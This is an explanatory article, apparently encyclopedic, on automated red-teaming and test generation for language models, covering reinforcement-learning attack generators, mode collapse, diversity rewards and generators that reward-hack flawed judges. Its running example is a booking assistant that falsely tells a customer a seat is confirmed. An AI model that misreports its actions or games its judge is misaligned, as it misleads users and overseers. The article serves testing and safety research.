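# Automated generation of test cases for evaluating AI systems, and the criteria that guide the generators

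## The parts of an automated test: target, generator and judge

Automated test generation is the use of computer programs to write tests for other computer systems. Software engineers have studied it since the 1970s. AI developers now use it to look for faults in language models, the programs behind chatbots, and in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The program that writes the tests is often a language model too. Someone has to decide what makes a test worth keeping, and that decision shapes what the program produces. If the program is rewarded for finding failures, it will produce tests that cause failures, while rewarding it for novelty will lead to unusual tests, whether or not developers need them.

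The *target* is the AI system under test. The *generator* is the program or model that produces test inputs. A *test case* is an input or a whole scenario, plus a way to decide whether the target's response is acceptable. The *judge* makes that decision, and may be a person, a program or another model. A *specification* states what the target should and should not do. The *selection criterion* is the quantity the tester uses to reward, keep or discard what the generator produces. Other writers use different terms. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into input, program, output and "oracle", its term for the judge. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the judge a "grader".

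### One test of a booking assistant

Suppose a travel-booking assistant built on a language model chats with customers and can call an airline's reservation system. The only rule in its specification is that it must never say it has made a booking when it has not.

In one test case, a customer asks an assistant for a seat on Friday's 9:40 flight from Lisbon to Madrid and agrees to the price. The tester has replaced the real reservation system with a simulated one, which returns a timeout error and records nothing. The assistant passes if its reply neither states nor implies that the customer has a seat. It fails this run because it replies that the seat is confirmed and that a receipt will follow by email, although the simulated database is empty.

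A judge who read only the conversation would have found a polite and complete answer. Anthropic uses almost the same example to distinguish the transcript, which records what an agent said and did, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. The judge needs both the transcript and the outcome to check this rule.

Even a specification this small leaves gaps. An assistant that turned every customer away would never break the rule, so a usable specification would also require it to make bookings when it can. The rule is also hard to apply to some replies. "You're all set for Friday" surely implies a booking, but it is unclear whether "I've put your request through" does. Anthropic's working standard is that two experts in the field, judging separately, should reach the same verdict on a good test case, and they might well disagree about the second reply.

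### The loop

Write *G* for the generator, *f* for the target, *V* for the judge and *J* for the selection criterion. Automated testing then repeats four steps:

1. The generator *G* draws an input *x*.
2. The target returns a response *y* = *f*(*x*). For an agent, *y* includes the state in which it leaves its surroundings, such as the contents of the database.
3. The judge scores the pair: *V*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable.
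4. The criterion *J* gives *x* a number, which may depend on *y* and on the verdict. The tester's program keeps or discards *x* accordingly, or uses the number to adjust *G* before the next draw.

Language models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so testers often repeat steps 2 and 3 on one input and record how often the target fails. (The letters vary across the literature. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write *J* for the judge.)

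*V* indicates whether the target did something wrong, while *J* indicates whether the tester wants more inputs like this one. The two are easy to confuse because the simplest criterion sets *J* equal to *V* and keeps whatever makes the target fail. Other criteria can ignore the verdict, for instance by rewarding inputs that differ from all earlier ones. Where *J* does depend on *V*, the judge's mistakes affect the search. A judge that wrongly fails a certain kind of harmless reply will steer the generator toward inputs that produce that reply.

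### Why programs write tests

The plainest reason to generate tests automatically is the work of writing them by hand. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that writing hundreds of test cases by hand can be hard, and advises them to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by people. According to the company's guide to agent testing, 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures are a good start for an agent early in development, but a mature agent may need a larger and harder set to reveal smaller effects. Another reason is that developers train language models on text from the web. Once a test and its answers are published there, a later model may have learned both, and a high score would then reflect memory as well as ability.

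A test is also limited by what its author thinks to try. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) began the work reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* after one of them worked over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters into the commands, and these crashed basic programs that people used every day. So they wrote a program called fuzz, which produces a stream of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities across several versions of the UNIX operating system. Between about a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung on each version that they tested fully. One of those versions was a commercial release that its vendor had already tested, and it did hardly better than the rest.

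Engineers now call this method fuzzing. It is a rough form of random testing, which draws inputs independently by chance. Search-based testing adds feedback. A "fitness function", an older name for a selection criterion, scores each input by how near it comes to some goal, and the program keeps altering the better-scoring inputs to try to improve them. The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) states that the method works for any goal the tester can measure.

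*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) separates the criterion from the judge in its driver-assistance example. Each test input is a road. A simulator drives the car along it, and the fitness function returns the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. The judge declares a failure only when that distance passes a threshold, meaning that the car has left the lane. Because the fitness function is graded, a road that makes the car drift a little scores better than one that does not, and this difference can guide the search before any failure has occurred. With *J* = *V*, the search would have no such guidance until it found a failure by chance. A tester could guide the booking assistant's generator in the same way by scoring how strongly each reply suggests that a booking was made, from the lowest score for an honest report of the timeout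 to the highest for a definite confirmation.

### The oracle problem

These methods do not check whether an answer is right. Miller and colleagues stated that they counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung. They did not check the output of programs that finished normally, so a calculator that returned 5 for 2 + 2 would have passed.

Software engineers call the missing part a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. The difficulty of knowing the right output for a given input is the *oracle problem*. In a classic 1982 statement of the problem, Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists, or if one exists in principle but working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) and found that methods for generating inputs had advanced a long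 way, but that none of these advances addressed the checking of outputs, which remained a bottleneck.

Automating only the generator can create more work for the people who judge the results. If a program writes 100,000 conversations for the booking assistant and a person needs two minutes to judge each, judging them all takes more than a year and a half of full-time work. Barr and colleagues call this the human oracle cost, and add that arbitrary machine-made inputs take longer to judge than realistic ones because the person must first work out what is happening in them.

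Testers have found judges that require less work, but each misses some kinds of fault. A crash is an error in almost any program, so a fuzzer can count crashes without a specification, but it would miss the booking assistant's false confirmation, which doesn't cause a crash. Other techniques compare two runs, or two programs, and treat disagreement as a warning. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022) describes a common choice in search-based testing, which is to record the program's current behaviour and report any later change. This protects against new faults but records existing ones as correct behaviour.

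Barr and colleagues define two properties of a judge by comparing it with an ideal "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. A judge is *sound* if everything it accepts is acceptable, so an unsound judge misses failures. It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is acceptable, so an incomplete judge raises false alarms. For example, a crude judge for the booking assistant might report a failure whenever the database is empty and the reply contains the word "booked". This judge is neither sound nor complete, because with an empty database it wrongly passes "You're all set for Friday" and wrongly fails "I'm sorry, nothing has been booked".

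Language models now also serve as judges, and they handle varied phrasing far better than a word search does. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle for ordinary software, argue that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes only how a verdict was reached. It doesn't identify the basis for the verdict, which could be a written rule, a second program, a person's criteria, or only what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal's view of which sources deserve more trust is a conceptual argument, and they give no error rates for it.

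*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compares how many bugs a test generator catches when it is given different instructions and information. Language models wrote small Python functions from short, incomplete descriptions, and 30 of the 48 drafts contained bugs. A second model then wrote tests for them. When it saw only the description, its tests caught none of the 30 buggy drafts, and doubling the number of tests raised that to 3. Telling it to try invalid inputs and edge cases raised it to 18. When the model was given the specification as a list of rules, its tests caught all 30. On three trickier functions, the edge-seeking tests written without the rules also wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written with the rules.

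One of those false alarms shows how a test can pair a reasonable input with a wrong verdict. The function turns a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. The model without the rules tested zero, a reasonable input, but made up the expected result, an error that the specification did not require. These were small tasks, with rules that Haeri and Ghelichi mostly wrote themselves, though the gap was wider still on six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards (100% of bugs caught with the rules, against 32% without). The rules also help only with the cases they cover. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted those about invalid input, the number of buggy drafts detected, from the same set, fell from 30 to 6.

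### Three purposes of testing

A tester who wants to know whether the booking assistant can ever break its rule needs only one confirmed failure, and how it was found hardly matters. The criterion should favour conditions that make failures more likely, such as timeouts, impatient customers and sudden changes of plan. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this debug testing.

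Measuring how often the assistant fails is a different task. Let *D* be the distribution of requests that real customers make. The failure rate is the probability that *V*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* is drawn from *D*. To estimate it, the tester must sample from *D* or correct for sampling from another distribution. Frankl and colleagues use the term operational testing for imitating ordinary use and waiting for failures to occur. Suppose that the reservation system times out once in 1,000 requests, and that the assistant falsely confirms 40% of those bookings and no others. Its failure rate in use is 4 in 10,000. A generator rewarded for finding failures will soon send only requests that time out, and 40% of its tests will fail. Both figures are correct, but a manager who mistook 40% for the failure rate in use would overestimate that rate by a factor of a thousand.

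Frankl and colleagues used mathematical models to test most developers' assumption that hunting for bugs is also the best way to make software reliable. In the models, the tester repairs every failure found, and neither bug hunting nor testing on typical use always produced the more reliable program. A method that finds many failures can leave the program less reliable than another method would if those failures almost never occur in use. However, the models weight failures only by frequency, and a rare false confirmation that strands a family abroad may deserve repair before a common one that somebody can sort out with a phone call.

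The last purpose is comparison, either between two systems or between a system and its earlier version. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the generator makes the target fail. Small samples give wide margins of error and unreliable comparisons, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns, drawing on earlier statistical work. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about errors that more data cannot fix. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each figure validly measures its quantity. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, for example, fails the first condition.

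Published attack success rates can easily violate the first condition. Suppose two booking assistants are equally reliable, each failing a certain scenario 5% of the time. A tester who runs the scenario once can expect a success rate of 5%, while one who runs it ten times and counts the attack as successful if any run fails can expect about 40%, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The second condition does not hold if, say, one assistant usually writes "confirmed" and the other "all set", but the judge recognises only "confirmed" as a claim to have booked.

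A generator that adapts to its target can also bias a comparison between two assistants. If it has adapted to one assistant, and the tester then runs the inputs it kept on both, that assistant will tend to look worse even when the two are equally good. The tester can remove this bias by starting the generator afresh against each assistant with the same budget. The result then measures how easily this particular generator can make each assistant fail, which may not match how often either will mislead a customer.

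## Rewarding the generator for failures

Under the simplest selection criterion, *J* = *V*, the generator earns a reward for every response that the judge marks as a failure. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of fluent questions, and a tester can then train it to write more of the questions that produce failures. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did both in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before others do.

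### Half a million questions for one chatbot

The researchers tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted in training). The generator was also Gopher, with different instructions. To find offensive replies, they used a classifier, a smaller model that takes a conversation and returns the probability that a reply is offensive. They trained it on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots, and it agreed with that dataset's labels about 85% of the time. They counted a reply as a failure if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.5.

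Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions. In zero-shot generation, the model gets an instruction and no examples. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. Nothing steered Gopher toward questions that would cause failures, yet 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) were offensive.

Few-shot generation adds examples to the instruction. For each new question, a program chose five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. It was about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question whose reply had scored 0.9 for offensiveness as one whose reply had scored 0.1.

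Supervised learning changes the model itself. Perez and colleagues adjusted Gopher's parameters to make the failing questions more probable, with only one pass through the questions to preserve the model's variety. Reinforcement learning then continues from that model by trial and error: the generator writes a question, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and the training program makes highly rewarded questions more likely. Perez and colleagues also penalized the generator for drifting too far from its starting point, and tried three penalty strengths.

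The comparison used 2,598 questions from each method, the number of opening questions in the human-written dataset. Self-BLEU measured variety by scoring how closely each question's wording matched the most similar question in a sample of 1,000, so a lower score means more variety. A second measure counted how many of the three-word sequences were distinct.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
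|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Each method found more failures than the one above it but produced less varied questions. The change was steepest when the penalty fell from 0.40 to 0.35, which doubled the failure rate and removed almost half of the distinct sequences. At a penalty of 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the same word and were versions of a single question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

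Variety does not always fall this much. With a smaller generator of 7 billion parameters, few-shot generation that strongly favoured earlier failures raised the rate of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU hardly changed (32.5 to 33.7). However, the share of offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. The generator was getting offensive replies partly by asking offensive questions, which are less useful to a developer who wants to know how the chatbot treats polite customers.

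The content of the failures was also informative. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often went with a verdict of "offensive", and 37 of them never occurred in the human-written dataset. One offensive joke occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text, and developers could remove it from there. The researchers also replaced the classifier with simple programs that looked for other faults. One program searched the replies to the original 500,000 questions and found 1,709 that contained a run of 13 words copied from the training text. Another found phone numbers in 3,206 replies to 100,000 questions that asked for one, and some of these numbers belonged to real people.

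### The training objective

Reinforcement learning needs a single quantity to increase. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *α* KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

Here *J* scores the whole generator, where earlier it scored a single input. The generator writes input *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and *p*₀(*x*) is the same probability for the untrained generator (the copy from before reinforcement learning). The judge's score *r*(*x*, *y*) runs from 0 (certainly acceptable) to 1 (certainly a failure). E is the average over the inputs that the generator writes and the responses that the target gives. If the objective were only this average score, a generator could maximize it by writing its highest-scoring input every time.

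KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained generator has moved from the untrained one:

KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

It is zero if nothing has changed. A generator that now writes only one input, which it used to write once in 1,000 attempts, has a divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The penalty keeps the inputs readable, since the untrained generator would hardly ever write gibberish, and it also discourages repetition. The weight *α* sets how much each unit of divergence costs. (Perez and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of *α* and the reward a weight of 1 − *α*, and used −log(1 − *r*) as the reward, so the penalties in the table above do not carry over to the calculation below.)

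It is possible to work out which generator maximises *J*. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one input to another cannot help. Apart from a constant, the gain from adding probability to *x* is *r*(*x*) − *α* log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is the average score over the target's responses to *x*. This gain must therefore be the same for every input, and solving for *p* gives

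*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*α*)

So the ideal generator produces each input with probability proportional to its probability under the untrained generator, *p*₀, times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, *r*. Suppose a rare trick has *p*₀ = 0.001 and *r* = 0.9, while an ordinary prompt has *p*₀ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3. Their relative probabilities under the ideal generator depend only on their weights, *p*₀ exp(*r*/*α*).

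| *α* | Weight of the trick | Weight of the ordinary prompt | Trick's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 × e³ ≈ 0.020 | 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 × e⁹ ≈ 8.1 | 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 × e¹⁸ ≈ 66,000 | 0.1 × e⁶ ≈ 40 | 99.9% |

At *α* = 0.3 the trick is still a small part of what the generator writes. At 0.1 it is about four times as likely as the ordinary prompt, and at 0.05 about 1,600 times as likely. The two are equally likely when *α* equals the difference in their rewards divided by the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities, 0.6/log 100 ≈ 0.13. A tester who changes *α* slightly around this value will get a very different set of tests from the same generator, target and judge.

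### One trick, many times

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a trained generator to a few kinds of output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that a collapsed generator is often the optimal solution to the training objective, so collapse can happen even when training works perfectly. They give *α* = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two inputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the optimal generator writes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as often.

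A judge that returns only pass or fail avoids these small differences in reward, at least when the target responds to each input the same way every time. All failing inputs then get the same boost, so their relative proportions stay the same for any value of *α*. Suppose the booking assistant always falsely confirms a seat after a timeout or when a customer changes the passenger's name halfway through. If the untrained generator writes about timeouts fifty times as often as about name changes, the ideal trained generator will too.

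*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the pass-or-fail case more closely. Without the penalty, a generator that always repeats one failing input scores as well as one that writes a thousand different ones. With a very small penalty, the best generator is the untrained one restricted to failing inputs, with all its variety among them intact. Most testers would want that generator, but a real neural network can usually only approximate it, so the objective has to rank imperfect candidates.

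Dymetman illustrates the ranking with five possible outputs, three of which earn the reward. One candidate earns it 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original proportions among the three. Another earns it 98% of the time but produces the same output in 88% of its attempts. When *α* is below about 0.06, the second candidate ranks higher because the penalty for its loss of variety is smaller than the gain from five more percentage points of success.

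Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that a high success rate against one model may reveal little about others. They used plain reinforcement learning to train a generator against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and the generator made that model fail on 98% of attempts. When they tried its prompts on ten other models, the success rate was 91% on one and zero on the other nine, including a later version of the same small Gemma model. These were small or middling models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a developer who tested only the original target might read the 98% as evidence of widespread weakness and, after fixing one fault, take a rate near zero as evidence of safety.

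*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards mode collapse comes from maximising average reward. The KL penalty is a weak defence because it counteracts this pressure without removing its source. Researchers have therefore tried to reward variety directly or to change what the generator maximises.

### When the judge pays for false alarms

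The *r* in the objective is the judge's score, which may be wrong. The calculation in the worked example would be the same if the trick drew a harmless reply that the judge mistook for a failure. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. The generator is rewarded for every false alarm but not for real failures that the judge misses, so training steers it away from those failures.

Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier to judge the responses of a chatbot that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The generator learned to write violent or hateful requests, which the chatbot properly refused. In the examples they print, the classifier gave these refusals scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while a second judge gave them 0.02 or less. The refusals often repeated the violent terms of the request, which may have misled the classifier. The problem occurred with three different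 training methods and eased when the researchers trained with the second judge instead. They had used the hate-speech classifier for older models without safety training, so a judge that is adequate for one target may fail on a better-behaved one.

Not every generator finds such a loophole. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compared its judge's scores with those of other classifiers and found that they agreed closely, which suggests that its generator had not simply learned to exploit one classifier's quirks. However, the other classifiers may share the judge's blind spots, which would make this check less reliable.

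Newer and much stronger judges also give undeserved rewards. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trains against filters for financial chatbots. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, judged whether each attack achieved its assigned goal. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had credited as successes, but for reasons that suggested a kind of misbehaviour other than the assigned goal. One researcher read all 274 and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the researchers had chosen suspicious cases, this does not give the judge's overall error rate. They also point out that a mistaken verdict does not prove that the generator has learned to exploit it.

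Sometimes the fault is in the test input. In another of the bank's tasks, the generator must write a text that contains a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector will miss. A generator can appear to succeed by leaving the number out or changing a digit. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit only if the original detail is present. Someone had to think of this check and add it to the judge's verdict.

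A judge's false alarms can also change which method looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected success rates of the kind papers report for these false alarms, and in one comparison the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest.

### A generator for goals it has not seen

The generators described so far each learned to cause failures that an existing judge could recognise. A developer with a new worry, such as a coding assistant importing software packages that do not exist, would have to find a judge for it and train the generator again. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) wanted a single generator that could write an attack for any goal described in ordinary language.

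Their training begins with a large open model, which writes specific examples of each goal and various ways to disguise the request. A program combines these into 36,220 instructions, each with a goal, an example and a disguise. The large model also writes five yes-or-no questions for each goal, which a judge can use to check the target's response. The generator, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B, writes five attempts for each instruction. An attempt earns 1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if it fails, and −0.2 if the program cannot find a properly formatted attack in the output. The training method compares the five attempts and makes the better ones more likely.

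Using the target model as its own judge generally produced more effective generators than using Qwen3-8B. This is a little surprising, since a model that does not recognise a harmful request might also fail to recognise its own harmful reply.

The best generator succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training, such as insults and threats, up from 34% before training. On kinds of goal not used in training, such as producing malware or code with invented packages, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. Another generator, trained against a different target, reached 38% on these new goals. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the kinds of goal in the training set. For some of the new goals, success peaked early in training, while results on the kinds used in training kept improving.

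The smaller gain is in one way better evidence, because the generator could not have learned to exploit the scoring method. For the unseen goals, Padmakumar and colleagues replaced the model judge with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. But these detectors also make mistakes. The malware detector checks only whether the response contains code, and it does not recognise every programming language. On some unseen goals, both the trained and untrained generators scored zero because the instructions no longer matched what the detector checks for. Each result also comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of an eight-point gain another run would reproduce.

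The researchers trained generators against three targets and tested every generator on two, so each faced at least one target it had not trained against. The trained generators consistently outperformed the untrained model. This is more encouraging than Lee and colleagues' results of 98% and zero, although for familiar goals, generators that had not trained against Google's Gemma model did less well against it.

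Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in this generator. They had seen it in earlier experiments, where they trained for one goal at a time and used a garak detector directly as the judge. Those generators sometimes copied the example in their instructions, and the one for malware learned to make a vague request for a script, because any code triggered the detector. The researchers credit the improvement to detailed instructions and a wide range of judging questions. This is plausible, since a shortcut that works for one goal will often earn no reward on another. But they changed both the judge and the number of goals, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They looked for reward hacking by reading samples, which can miss subtler cases.

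Training alone did not make the attacks more varied. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the successful attacks for each goal were, and on average the untrained model's attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Still, none of the trained generators kept repeating one attack, as Perez and colleagues' generator had repeated one question. The KL penalty can hardly explain this, because its weight was only 0.001. A likelier reason is that every instruction required a particular example and disguise, so a generator that ignored the instructions and repeated one attack would often have missed its goal. Among the trained generators, the more successful ones tended to be more varied. When the researchers added an explicit reward for variety, one generator became both more varied and more successful on unseen goals, but training collapsed with the settings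 that had previously worked best.

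## Rewarding variety

A generator rewarded only for finding failures gets no extra reward for finding a second kind once it has found the first. Researchers have therefore added variety to the selection criterion, where "variety" can mean three different things.

*Novelty* is the distance between a single test and the tests that came before it. *Diversity* describes a whole set of tests, and is usually measured as the average distance between pairs of them. *Coverage* is the share of a defined space that a set reaches, so measuring it requires a list of categories, or cells, and a rule that assigns each test to a cell.

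Suppose the tester of the booking assistant draws up a 16-cell grid that crosses four system faults (a timeout, a sold-out flight, a declined card, a changed price) with four kinds of customer (patient, hurried, changing the passenger's name, booking for a group). All earlier tests had a patient customer, a timeout and a flight from Lisbon to Madrid. The tester measures the distance between tests by comparing their wording.

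| New set of 16 tests | Novelty | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old Lisbon conversation, with a few words changed to fit each cell | Low | Low | 16 of 16 |
| Sixteen patient customers who meet a timeout, each with a different trip and way of writing | High | High | 1 of 16 |
| Sixteen near-copies of one new conversation about a school trip and a declined card | High | Low | 1 of 16 |

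Which set is more useful depends on where the faults are. If the assistant falsely confirms bookings after a declined card, the second set will miss the error, but the first set will miss it if it happens only when customers write long, rambling messages.

### Four ways to reward it

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* adds a novelty bonus to the KL-penalised objective. The bonus shrinks the more a new question resembles the questions the generator has already written, so a question that earned a high reward the first time earns less when the generator repeats it. The method measures similarity in wording with Self-BLEU and similarity in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

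The objective also includes an entropy bonus, −log *p*(*x*), which rewards the generator for being less predictable. On its own, this bonus slightly increased variety in meaning and left variety in wording unchanged. The novelty bonuses increased variety more, and all the terms together increased it most. The researchers explain that a generator can behave randomly and still keep drawing on questions it has already asked, because only the novelty bonus depends on a memory of them. They also tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's responses, but it didn't produce comparably varied questions.

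With this method, a generator of only 137 million parameters found 196 questions that drew "toxic" replies from Llama 2, a chatbot that had given none on an existing set of test prompts. Some of the printed examples are doubtful. When asked what a child can do for a parent, the chatbot replied that children cannot provide any form of support, and the classifier rated this 85% likely to be toxic. The reply is false and odd, but hardly abusive. A novelty bonus can lead a generator to new false alarms as easily as to new failures. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewards based on past questions encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

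Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, reward coverage instead. Their program keeps an archive, a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles with room for one prompt in each cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then its attack style.
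3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from.
4. The target responds, and a judge compares this response with the one that the destination's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

Moving prompts between cells lets the search take a trick that works for one risk and adapt it to another. The method did worse when the researchers removed this feature. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against two small Llama models, and 98% against two other small models. The stored prompts were selected for their success, so these rates aren't comparable with the share of all attempts that succeed.

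Without step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because the program reused effective prompts in many cells. A grid full of near-copies still counts as complete coverage. The program also doesn't check that a rewritten prompt belongs in its cell. One of the two classifiers that scored the results checked the risk category of the response, but neither checked the attack style. The grid's second dimension therefore records the attack style the program specified, which may differ from what the rewriting model produced. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold instead of limiting each cell to one.

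Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first have a language model write a long list of varied goals, each with a question for the judge. One harmless goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, and the question is whether the response does so. The generator then learns to achieve these goals. Its attacks scored as diverse on standard measures, but the researchers read them and found that it often relied on a small set of tactics. They therefore had it make several attempts in sequence, showed it the earlier attempts each time, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing from those before it. They also designed a measure of difference that focuses on style and tactics. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more diverse than those of earlier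 general methods and remained highly effective.

The last approach changes what the generator aims for. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the ideal GFlowNet writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a generator that maximises average reward writes only the first. Lee and colleagues define the reward *R*(*x*) as the judge's score times the prompt's probability under the untrained generator, each raised to an adjustable power. Training then reduces this quantity:

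[log(*Z* *p*(*x*)) − log *R*(*x*)]²

*Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate it, so the program estimates it during training. If the squared term is zero for every prompt, then *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, so the probability of each prompt is proportional to its reward, as intended.

The ideal generator under the KL penalty also gives each prompt a probability proportional to a weight, *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*α*), and with suitable settings the two formulas coincide. The training differs, however, because the squared term penalises the generator for writing a rewarded prompt too rarely as well as too often, and the program can replay old discoveries that the generator has stopped producing. Lee and colleagues still found the adjustable powers hard to set. They added a second stage, in which a fresh copy of the original model learns to imitate every prompt that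 passed two thresholds, all weighted equally.

GFlowNets have other weaknesses. *DiveR-CT* points out that proportional sampling gives the generator no incentive to search for new kinds of attack. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, call the method notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, especially when rewards are noisy. Their version compares prompts in pairs so that it doesn't have to estimate *Z*, which cancels in the ideal ratio *p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*′) = *R*(*x*)/*R*(*x*′).

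In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to attack the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Supervised learning alone gave a success rate of 8% and an average similarity of 0.62 between attacks. After both of Lee and colleagues' stages, success was 79% and similarity 0.54, so the attacks became both more effective and more varied. Ozcam and colleagues didn't compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the GFlowNet. They concede that similarity remained high but argue that the high toxicity of the attacks offsets this. Toxicity doesn't make up for similarity, however, when a developer wants to find different faults.

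### Investigator agents

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator, called an investigator, that receives a description of something the target might say and writes a prompt to make the target say it. In the simplest version, the description is an exact string of text, *y*.

Let *q* stand for the probabilities that the target model assigns to text, and *p*(*x* | *y*) for the probability that the investigator writes prompt *x* when given *y*. Training maximises

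*L* = E[log *q*(*y* | *x*)] + *β*₁ E[−log *p*(*x* | *y*)] − *β*₂ E[−log *q*(*x*)]

The first term measures success by how probable the prompt makes the desired string. The second is the investigator's entropy, which is high when the investigator spreads its attempts over many prompts. The third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which keeps them fluent.

When both weights equal 1, the three terms combine into a single one. For a given *y*,

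*L* = E[log(*q*(*x*) *q*(*y* | *x*)/*p*(*x* | *y*))] = log *q*(*y*) − KL(*p*(*x* | *y*) ‖ *q*(*x* | *y*))

The investigator cannot affect log *q*(*y*), so it does best by making *p*(*x* | *y*) equal to *q*(*x* | *y*), which reduces the divergence to zero. By Bayes' rule, *q*(*x* | *y*) is proportional to *q*(*x*) *q*(*y* | *x*). This posterior distribution gives the probability that each prompt came before *y*, given that the target produced *y*. An ideal investigator therefore samples from all the prompts that could plausibly have led to *y*, in proportion to this probability.

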